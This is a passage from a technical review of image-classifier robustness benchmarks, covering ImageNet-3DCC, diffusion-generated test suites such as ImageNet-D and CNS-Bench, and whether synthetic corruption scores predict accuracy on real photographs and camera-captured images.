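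A second check tested whether estimated depth can replace true depth, which is unavailable for ImageNet photographs. Kar and colleagues made 1,280 corrupted images from Replica, a collection of digital copies of indoor spaces, first using true depth and then using depth estimated by a network called MiDaS. Across three corruptions, the errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, so estimated depth is a usable substitute indoors. This is weaker evidence for ImageNet, where many pictures show animals and vehicles outdoors. According to their project poster, the depth estimates for ImageNet-3DCC also came from a different estimator, developed in the Omnidata project.

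Kar and colleagues measured how much the suites overlap by correlating the surface-normal network's errors for pairs of corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.32 between two 2D corruptions, 0.28 between two 3D ones and 0.30 between a 2D and a 3D one. They conclude that 3DCC is diverse and doesn't overlap significantly with the 2D suite. The correlations support a weaker claim, that a 3D corruption has about as much in common with a 2D one as two 2D corruptions have with each other. The means differ by only 0.04 at most, and a low mean can hide a few closely related pairs, such as the two kinds of motion blur.

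Their training results are closer to the overlap score of Laugros and colleagues, because they show how much training on one suite helps with the other. The table shows errors in estimating surface normals, multiplied by 100.

| Training | 2D corruptions | 3D corruptions | After Effects images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruptions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| 2D corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| 2D and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

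Training on 2D corruptions cut the error by 10% on the 2D suite but by only 3% on the 3D suite, so the 3D suite includes problems that training on 2D corruptions leaves mostly unsolved. The gains in the last row are harder to interpret because they come partly from training on the test corruptions. The training images for that row included focus blur, camera motion and new lighting, all of which are in the 3D test, and the After Effects images also have focus blur.

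### ImageNet-3DCC

In *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* (Kar, Yeo and Zamir, 2022), the suite became a benchmark for classifiers made from the ImageNet validation images. Croce and colleagues, who added it to their leaderboard in May 2022, list 12 corruptions at five levels each:

- near focus and far focus
- XY-motion blur and Z-motion blur
- fog 3D
- flash
- ABR compression, CRF compression and bit error
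- low-light noise, ISO noise and color quantization

The eight missing types are shadow, multi-illumination, the four view changes, occlusion and scale. All of them need a mesh, which ImageNet doesn't have. Flash also uses a mesh in the original suite, but a depth map would in principle be enough to approximate it, because a flash sits at the camera and lights only what the camera sees.

Losing occlusion matters most. 3DCC has a realistic test with partly hidden objects, which ImageNet-C lacks, but its ImageNet version leaves the gap open.

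ImageNet-3DCC is scored by mCE, with AlexNet's errors on the 3D corruptions as the baseline, so AlexNet scores 100 on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC even if one is much harder for it. A network with an mCE of 60 on ImageNet-C and 70 on ImageNet-3DCC has a smaller lead over AlexNet on the 3D images, but it may not make more mistakes there. Plain accuracy is better for comparing the suites' difficulty. For the two small transformers that Cha and colleagues tested, average accuracy at level 5 was 3 to 4 points higher on ImageNet-3DCC than on ImageNet-C.

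Networks rank similarly on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, but Kar and colleagues point out two differences. ANT, which trains on deliberately harmful noise, has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C but about the same mCE on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps much more on ImageNet-C. Noise and blur make up about half of each suite, so the mix of corruption families doesn't obviously explain these differences. The training methods, which researchers had developed and compared on ImageNet-C, may suit flat corruptions better.

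Croce and colleagues cited a similar concern, possible overfitting to ImageNet-C, as one reason for adding the 3D suite, but they kept sorting their leaderboard by ImageNet-C results.

Kar and colleagues acknowledge that the corruptions can be only as good as the 3D data behind them, that the set is not exhaustive, and that their experiments don't fully compare robustness methods. They also didn't balance the types of corruption. Three of the 12 types in ImageNet-3DCC are video compression or transmission faults, so these make up a quarter of the corruption errors in the average. Only one type is a weather effect, and the set doesn't include snow or frost.

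### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use ImageNet-3DCC as a second or third suite beside ImageNet-C, and they score it in different ways. *Suppress and Diversify* reports mCE on a 100-class version, so its results can't be compared with those of Cha and colleagues, who report plain accuracy at level 5 on the standard 5,000-image subset from Croce and colleagues' leaderboard.

Used alongside ImageNet-C, ImageNet-3DCC can show whether an improvement carries over to a second set of corruptions. Cha and colleagues found that merging more patches in later layers and fewer in early ones raised ViT-S's accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-C and 0.9 on ImageNet-3DCC. For DeiT-S, the gains were 1.2 and 0.8 points. The method helped DeiT-S on all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types and on 10 of the 12 3D types. The losses on the other two, fog and color quantization, were at most 0.2 points, or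 ten images in 5,000, which is too small to indicate a real weakness.

The corruptions are also used beyond classification. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) provides software for testing object detectors on ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types and eight of the 3D Common Corruptions, leaving out flash and the three video faults.

Flat corruptions remain in use even where distance matters a great deal. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models on road scenes with fog, motion blur, glare and lens occlusion. A flat corruption suits lens occlusion, because dirt on the lens doesn't depend on how far away the scene is. But the motion blur is also flat, a horizontal smear 15 to 34 pixels long over the whole picture, and the fog covers everything with an opacity between 40% and 80%. At 60% opacity, a car 5 meters ahead and a truck 20 meters ahead both keep 40%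 of their weight in the picture. In the fog model with β at 0.1, the car would keep 61% and the truck 14%.

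## Benchmarks made with generative image models

In ImageNet-C, snow is a layer of streaks over the whole photograph. Real snow also lies on a car's roof or a dog's back, and a pixel formula that ignores the positions of objects can't put it there. A rendering program can, but it needs a 3D model of the scene. Image generators can draw a snow-covered car without a 3D model because they have learned what snow-covered cars look like from huge numbers of captioned pictures. They can also put a new background behind an object.

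### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion, the generator behind most of these benchmarks, is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step *t* rises, so the last image in the series is almost pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from $x_t$. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A text-to-image model also receives the user's prompt, converted into numbers, which guides every step toward pictures that fit the description. The program can also edit a photograph by starting from a partly noised copy, which keeps much of the original.

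The drawback is that the label may no longer match the image. A diffusion model redraws the picture, so a dog in the original may be missing from the result. ImageNet-C's fog may hide a dog but can't turn it into something else.

### Four earlier suites

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edit real photographs. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) and *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generate new images from prompts.

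| Suite | Images | What changes | Which images remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-E | 47,872 edits of 4,352 ImageNet photographs, chiefly of animals | Background, or the object's size, position or direction | All of them |
| LANCE | About 780 edits of photographs from 15 ImageNet classes | One element of the caption | Edits that pass automatic checks |
| Dataset Interfaces | New images matched to ImageNet's classes | 23 shifts, such as background, weather and lighting | Images that fit the class and the shift according to CLIP |
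| ImageNet-D | 4,835 new images of 113 classes | Background, texture or material | Images that four chosen models all got wrong and people could recognize |

In ImageNet-E, a mask marks the object's outline. The program either redraws the background around the object or cuts the object out, fills the hole and puts it back smaller, moved or rotated. To check for damage by the generator itself, Li, Chen and colleagues also added noise to the photographs and removed it without specifying any edit. ResNet-50 lost 2.0 points of accuracy on these copies, compared with 13.4 points when the background became busier. It also lost 7.3 points when the background became simpler, so visual clutter isn't the only cause, and losing the object's usual surroundings may matter too.

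LANCE uses a language model to choose how to edit each photograph. One network writes a caption for the photograph, the language model changes one element of the caption, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match. For example, changing the huskies in front of a sled to schnauzers made ResNet-50 miss the label "dog sled". ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% on the original photographs to 74.0% on the edited ones, but didn't change on photographs that Stable Diffusion had reconstructed without editing.

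Wrong labels could explain much of that drop. Prabhu and colleagues showed 50 edited images to 15 people, who found the original label still plausible for 95%. ResNet-50 would normally get about 80% of the other 5% right, so these could account for up to 4 of the 5.8 points. In one faulty edit for the class "space bar", a stapler replaced the typewriter, leaving no space bar in the image. A 5% failure rate is large next to a 5.8-point drop, though Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much. The reconstruction test can't detect them because it doesn't change the caption.

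Vendrow and colleagues found that a prompt can change more than the researcher intended. When they asked Stable Diffusion for plates in the grass, an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of them. This was mainly because nearly all the generated plates were empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them. On plates generated to look like ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without a shift, 75% in the grass, and 6% when the plates were empty. The researchers then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that the missing food was the main cause of the errors.

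### Keeping only the images that models get wrong

ImageNet-D began as a pool of images from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". The pool was easy. A large CLIP model labeled 94% to 96% of it correctly, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. Those four would score 0% on the result, however accurate they were on the pool. For any other model *f*, the score estimates

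$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{all four selecting models are wrong}\big)$$

which depends on how far *f* shares the mistakes of those four. Suppose models A, B and C are each right on 95% of a pool of 10,000 images, and a benchmark keeps only A's 500 errors. If B makes 400 of the same errors and C makes 50, B scores 20% and C scores 90%, though all three are equally accurate on the pool.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to real ImageNet photographs. LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 are models that answer questions about images.

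| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs the four got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that generated images can be as effective as real ones at revealing weaknesses that models share. But real photographs chosen this way were even harder than the generated images. Selection alone can therefore produce drops about as large as those from ImageNet to ImageNet-D, which reach 60 points, so those drops don't measure the effect of strange backgrounds and materials.

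The rows aren't comparable with each other either, because LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 had to choose between only two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP scored highest. Random guessing would get 50% right, so LLaVa did no better than chance.

Keeping only the images that models get wrong also raises the share of faulty images. If 100 of 10,000 generated pictures don't show the object, all four models will probably get them wrong. If the models also share errors on 2% of the good pictures, the final set has 198 good images and 100 faulty ones. Human checking is therefore essential. Zhang and colleagues used graduate students first and then 679 online workers, who agreed 91% of the time.

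### CNS-Bench and gradual shifts

Most of these suites treat a shift as either present or absent, although snow, for example, can range from a dusting to a deep cover. *CNS-Bench* (Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark; Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses shifts that grow step by step.

They first matched the generator to ImageNet with textual inversion, the method that Vendrow and colleagues had used for the plates. It adds an invented word for each class to the generator's vocabulary. Training leaves the generator's weights fixed and adjusts only the numbers that represent the word, so that prompts containing it help the generator predict the noise added to ImageNet's pictures of that class. The word for plates, for example, then means roughly "a plate as ImageNet shows plates". ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted images of 100 classes was 68% when the images were generated with ordinary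 class names and 74% when they were generated with the invented words.

The second step gives control over strength. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of corrections to a large network's weights. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each class and shift, so that adding it moves the generator's pictures from "fox", say, toward "fox in heavy snow". With θ as the original weights, the generator runs on

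$$\theta^*=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

where the scale *s* sets the strength. For 100 classes and 14 shifts, this took 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics cards.

Each series has six pictures made from the same random noise pattern, with *s* set to 0 (no shift), 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout takes shape, so a fox, for example, stays in roughly the same place while the snow builds up. Eight of the 14 shifts are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

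ImageNet-C has five hand-set levels for each corruption type, whereas CNS-Bench uses the same five scales for every shift. Shifts at the same scale can still differ in strength, because each adapter has its own effect. The lower levels are very mild. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. ResNet-50's accuracy on the finished benchmark falls from 91% at scale 0 to 89% at scale 1 and 72% at scale 2.5. An automatic measure of how well an image fits the shift rose in 73% of the steps from one scale to the next, so a higher scale usually means a stronger shift, but not always.

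### Failure points

A gradual series makes it possible to find where a classifier first goes wrong. For a picture $X(s)$ of class *c*, the failure point is

$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s : f(X(s))\neq c\}$$

In this invented example, three networks see the same series:

| Network | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Failure point | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1.5 | 3 of 6 |
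| B | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | 1.5 | 5 of 6 |
| C | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | 2.5 | 5 of 6 |

B and C are equally accurate, but B fails much earlier. A and B have the same failure point, but only B recovers. Because there are pictures only every half step, a failure point of 1.5 means that the first error came after 1 and no later than 1.5. The adapters can produce pictures in between to locate the error more precisely.

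Across many pictures, failures build up gradually for snow, while most failures for the cartoon style come at about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that networks may switch their answer to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That answer is arguably correct for a cartoon fox, so part of this sudden failure may come from the labels rather than poor recognition.

### Pictures that lose their object

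A strong adapter can distort an object beyond recognition. To measure how often this happens, Dünkel and colleagues generated series for the snow and cartoon shifts and dropped those whose unshifted picture was already poor. They accepted easy pictures automatically, and two people labeled each of the remaining 2,700 or so. At scale 1, 98% of the pictures were still clear examples of their class, but this fell to 71% at scale 2.5. Without a filter, many of the generator's mistakes would be counted as classifier errors.

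The usual filter measures how well CLIP matches a picture to a text such as "A picture of a fox" and discards poor matches. Dünkel and colleagues instead removed a picture if at least two of four tests flagged it. Two of the tests compare the picture with a text, and the other two compare it with the unshifted picture from the same series, using features from CLIP and DINOv2.

| Filter | Bad pictures removed (true positives) | Good pictures removed (false positives) | Correct decisions |
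|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text matching | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CNS-Bench's four tests | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures no longer show their object. Text matching would leave 10 bad pictures and 576 good ones, and the four tests would leave 12 bad and 792 good. The two sets have almost the same share of bad pictures, but text matching discards three times as many good ones.

Text matching tends to discard pictures that are hard to classify, which inflates a network's accuracy. For example, a fox half buried in snow matches the word "fox" less well than a fox in full view, and it is also harder to classify. Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of 600 clear pictures and 50% of 300 half-buried ones. Its accuracy on all 900 is 80%, but a filter that removed every half-buried fox would raise it to 95% without any change to the network. In the actual experiment, ResNet-50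 lost less accuracy on the pictures left by text matching than on those that people had approved. When the four tests were used to filter the pictures, its accuracy loss was much closer to the human-checked result.

The new filter also introduces bias. Dünkel and colleagues generated 70,000 series and tested models only on the 32,028 in which all six pictures passed. Using the same series at every strength makes the scales comparable but favors scenes in which the object survives a strong shift. This probably helps explain why ResNet-50 scores 91% on the finished benchmark's unshifted pictures, compared with 74% in the earlier, unfiltered test, although the choice of classes may also contribute. The researchers kept ImageNet-trained networks out of the filter to avoid favoring them. But the filter uses CLIP and DINOv2, which are also among the models tested, and this may inflate their scores.

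The filter keeps the labels fairly accurate. People checked 300 random pictures from the final set of 192,168 and found only three that no longer showed their labeled class.

### Rankings that change with shift and scale

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, including VMamba, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence, and DeiT3, a vision transformer with an updated training procedure. Their summary score is ImageNet-C's relative mCE, computed on the 14 shifts and scaled so that AlexNet scores 1 instead of 100.

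| Network | Accuracy at scale 0 | Accuracy at scale 2.5 | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 69% | 0.93 |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 0.69 |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 79% | 0.61 |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 80% | 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that transformers with modern training are more robust than modern convolutional networks, because DeiT3 loses less accuracy than ConvNeXt. But ConvNeXt does better on the other two measures of robustness. Its average accuracy over the six scales is 89%, compared with 87% for DeiT3, and it also scores higher when the researchers adjust each network's result for its accuracy on unshifted pictures.

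The order of the designs also depends on the shift and its scale. Under the painting style, ViT loses the least accuracy at low scales and the most at high ones. Under the cartoon style, the order is the same at every scale. With about 2,300 pictures for each shift and scale, the sampling error is roughly 0.8 points at 80% accuracy. A swing from best to worst is therefore probably real, but across 14 shifts and five scales, some small changes in rank will occur by chance.

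Because of these reversals, Dünkel and colleagues argue against reducing robustness to a single average and ask researchers to report accuracy at several shift strengths. They found the same kind of reversal when they tested ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths. Their argument is a good one, but 14 shifts at five strengths give 70 accuracies per network, and as with Dodge and Karam's curves, so many separate results don't produce a ranking. Dünkel and colleagues themselves rely on an average for their main comparisons. Publishing the average alongside the full curves seems the best compromise.

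### Remaining confounds and newer tests

Even after images that lost their object are filtered out, a classifier's failure may have a cause other than the intended shift. Generated pictures differ from photographs in ways that networks easily detect but people rarely notice. In *GenSyn10* (2026), every classifier tested could tell real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones with over 97% accuracy after training on pictures from the same generators. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated eight ImageNet classes with four current generators and found that networks still separated real from generated pictures very easily.

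The standard remedy is to compare generated pictures only with other generated pictures. CNS-Bench does this by measuring every loss relative to scale 0. For the same reason, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) had an image model redraw unedited pictures before comparing them with edited ones. This cancels the effect of flaws that harm both sets equally, but not of flaws that grow with the strength of the edit, as those from a LoRA adapter might. Even so, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* found that error on generated pictures gave at least a rough idea of the size of the error on real ones.

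Generators also make unrequested changes. In LANCE, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that should change and accepts an edit only if there is enough change inside it and little outside. This works for swapping an object but wouldn't work for fog, which should change the whole image. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in CNS-Bench may come from unrequested changes.

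Results may also depend on the generator. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) rebuilt its benchmark for image-editing programs with a second generator, and the rankings stayed largely the same. CNS-Bench uses only Stable Diffusion 2.0, and rebuilding it with another generator would show whether its rankings change.

Stronger evidence for generated tests comes from medicine. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from one make of scanner. They then used a generative model, though not a diffusion model, to make X-rays look as if they came from another make. Across 18 detectors, changes in performance on these images correlated at 0.93 with changes on real X-rays from the other scanner, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best simple alteration. With mammograms the correlation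 was only 0.69, and performance fell less on the generated images than on real ones, especially for one scanner. The generative model had also trained on images from the target scanners, so the method can't be used to predict performance on a scanner that nobody has used yet.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches for changes that make one particular system fail, rather than using a fixed test set. In a driving example, the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 meters ahead in the same lane. A diffusion model alters the vehicle ahead, and a second model answers questions about the failing pictures to find what they have in common. The next round tests that feature more narrowly. The search went from color in general to blue, green and teal, and it also picked out trucks. Teal wasn't on the researchers' original list.

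This gives engineers something specific to fix. But each system is tested on different pictures, so comparing the failure rates from two searches doesn't show which system is better. Mozumder and colleagues also assume that an edit leaves everything relevant to the rule unchanged. If the generator moves the vehicle into the next lane, accelerating may no longer be a mistake.

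## Whether synthetic scores predict accuracy on real photographs

Most people who test a classifier on ImageNet-C want to know how it will do on photographs without synthetic corruption. Two groups studied this question in 2020 and came to opposite conclusions. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic corruptions does little to predict robustness to natural distribution shifts. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that methods that help on ImageNet-C also help on real blurry photographs, and called this a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The two studies' measurements mostly agree, but the studies differ in which shifts they emphasize, which networks they compare and what they count as robustness.

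### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

A network that is better at recognition in general usually does better on every test set. Taori and colleagues remove this advantage with a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy of ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy. To find β, the researchers convert each accuracy *p* to its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit a straight line to the results for networks trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

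Networks A and B in the table come from their paper. Network C and the trend are invented. Suppose the new photographs halve an ordinary network's odds of being right. A network with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so β predicts 66.7% accuracy.

| Network | Standard photographs | New photographs | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
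| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |
| C (A after a harmful training method) | 60% | 55% | 42.9% | +12.1 points |

B is the most accurate on the new photographs but is less accurate than its standard accuracy predicts. C has the highest effective robustness but is the worst choice in practice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings. This is −20 points for C. The adversarially trained networks in the video tests similarly beat the trend but were less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

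### The evidence against synthetic scores

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Their natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which three of them had helped make by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. They also used the two video collections from Shankar and colleagues.

For ordinary networks, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and explained 95% of the variation on ObjectNet. Most robustness methods left networks close to the accuracy this relationship predicts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it didn't always help, and the gains were small. The best such network lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its standard accuracy.

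The next table shows the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and effective robustness on natural test sets. It leaves out the ordinary networks that define the trend. The four single corruptions use the saved ImageNet-C files.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video anchor frames | Worst nearby video frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
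| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |

The average corruption score barely predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. It is a noticeably better predictor on video frames, but no single corruption predicts effective robustness well on every natural shift.

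The last column probably reflects adversarially trained networks more than a general rule. These networks are steady across video frames and tend to handle noise better than fog. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 118 on fog, worse than AlexNet.

Some of these correlations also depend on how the corrupted images were produced. The correlation between brightness and ObjectNet is 0.48 with the saved files but 0.11 when the researchers' own program brightened the images in memory. The saved files contain extra JPEG compression, and the two programs may differ in other ways.

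Even a strong correlation, such as the one Gu and colleagues found between color changes and video stability, doesn't show that training against a corruption helps on real images. One network trained on images with changed saturation lost only 1 point under that corruption, while an ordinary network lost 12. But on video, the trained network lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary network's 19.

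### The evidence for synthetic scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the blur corruptions against real blur. They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for the class names plus the word "blurry". They also built ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 classes. The table gives error rates.

| Network | Clean images | ImageNet-C blurs | Real blurry photographs | ImageNet-R |
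|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| With ten times more labeled training data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| With AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| With adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% | 58.7% |

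DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on real blurry photographs by 7 points but slightly raise the error on clean images. The gain therefore can't come from better recognition in general, which effective robustness was designed to control for. Across all ten networks compared, the errors on synthetic and real blur correlate at about 0.87. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C's blurs can help researchers choose between training methods for blurry photographs.

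However, the same two methods lowered the error on synthetic blur by 20 points, almost three times as much as on real blur, so the synthetic result overstated the gain. The set of real blurry photographs also has only 1,000 images, too few to distinguish networks that scored 54.2%, 54.4% and 54.8%.

Two other datasets gave much less encouraging results. One contains shop fronts from Google Street View. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shops misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from the same region and 56.7% of pictures from France. DeepAugment raised the French error to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%. The other dataset varies the size, viewpoint and visibility of clothes. AugMix raised the average score on its shifted pictures from 55.1 to 57.3, but raised the score on unshifted pictures slightly more.

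Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested helped in every case. Their phrase "resounding validation" is fair for blur but too strong for ImageNet-C as a whole.

### How the same networks support both conclusions

How well synthetic scores predict accuracy on real photographs depends largely on what changes in the photographs. Blur removes fine detail, which many synthetic corruptions also damage. But French shop fronts differ in their architecture, and an object in ObjectNet may be upside down on a bed. None of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types resembles either change. In their own tests of DeepAugment, Taori and colleagues found effective robustness on ImageNet-R and on video anchor frames but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. A study's conclusion about the method would therefore depend on which of these datasets it used.

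The correlation also depends on which networks are included. Across all networks with some robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.35. Among those that used robustness methods other than adversarial training, it was 0.76. Networks trained on Instagram pictures can do well on ImageNet-R for a different reason, since Instagram has many drawings and paintings. Instagram training cut one large network's ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Including such networks weakens the correlation, even if it holds when the only choice is between data augmentations.

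### Choosing corruptions to predict natural shifts

If some corruptions predict robustness to real shifts better than others, a benchmark could use only those. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for rules to choose them by. They picked some of their six groups of overlapping corruptions at random and took the same number of corruptions from each, building 1,000 benchmarks for every combination of group count and corruptions per group. They then measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost on each benchmark and on five natural test sets, and correlated the synthetic losses with the natural ones.

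Benchmarks with six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six groups. With 18 corruptions, three from each group, the average rose to 0.748. Swapping corruptions so that some groups had many more than others lowered the average for 12-corruption benchmarks from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

The table compares the 18-corruption benchmarks with the older suites. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings.

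| Natural test set | New benchmarks | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The advantage over ImageNet-C is modest and comes entirely from drawings, renditions and ImageNet-A, a set of images that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong. On the two sets of more conventional photographs, ImageNet-C predicts accuracy slightly better. With only 21 networks, a correlation near 0.7 has a sampling error of about 0.1. Some of that error cancels when every test uses the same networks, but an average lead of 0.046 is still weak evidence for replacing a benchmark.

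Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, whereas Taori and colleagues report 0.25. The figures probably differ mainly because Laugros and colleagues correlate raw losses of accuracy. More accurate networks tend to lose less on both tests, which produces a correlation even if corruption scores add no information beyond clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues write that their networks have comparable clean accuracy, but the set includes ResNet-18, at about 70%, and ResNet-152, at about 78%. They also include ordinary networks, which Taori and colleagues leave out of their correlation.

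A network's ImageNet-C result is a decent predictor of its loss on ImageNetV2, but it adds very little once the network's clean accuracy is known.

### Photographing ImageNet again

A camera can also produce realistic corruptions. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them. They varied the room lights (on or off) and three camera settings: sensor sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and the width of the lens opening. The resulting suite, ImageNet-ES, includes 1,000 test pictures, each photographed with 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures under each lighting condition. Every photograph keeps the label of the picture on the screen.

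The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on the same 200 classes in each suite.

| Images used for fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With color changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by photographs from the studio | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

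The digital methods gained 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but lost 0.5 points on the camera images. That loss is too small to show harm, but the synthetic gain clearly didn't carry over. Training on studio photographs helped on ImageNet-ES, as expected when the training and test images come from the same studio.

The choice of severity is just as arbitrary when a camera produces the corruption. At the brightest of the 27 settings, the camera records a signal about 160,000 times as strong as at the darkest, so many photographs are nearly black or nearly white in any light. With the lights on, ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 4.5% at the worst setting to 79.0% at the best. Averaging over all 27 gives settings that no photographer would choose the same weight as the rest.

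The screen is another limitation, because it gives off its own light. Baek, Han and colleagues therefore made a second suite, ImageNet-ES Diverse, in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), which is also the source of the accuracies below. ImageNet-ES Diverse uses printed pictures, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which tests camera adjustments on both suites.

| | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
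|---|---|---|
| Light conditions | 2 | 6 |
| Test photographs | 64,000 | 192,000 |
| Average of 12 networks, automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of 12 networks, manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50, manual settings | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment, AugMix and more training data, manual settings | 61.4% | 23.6% |

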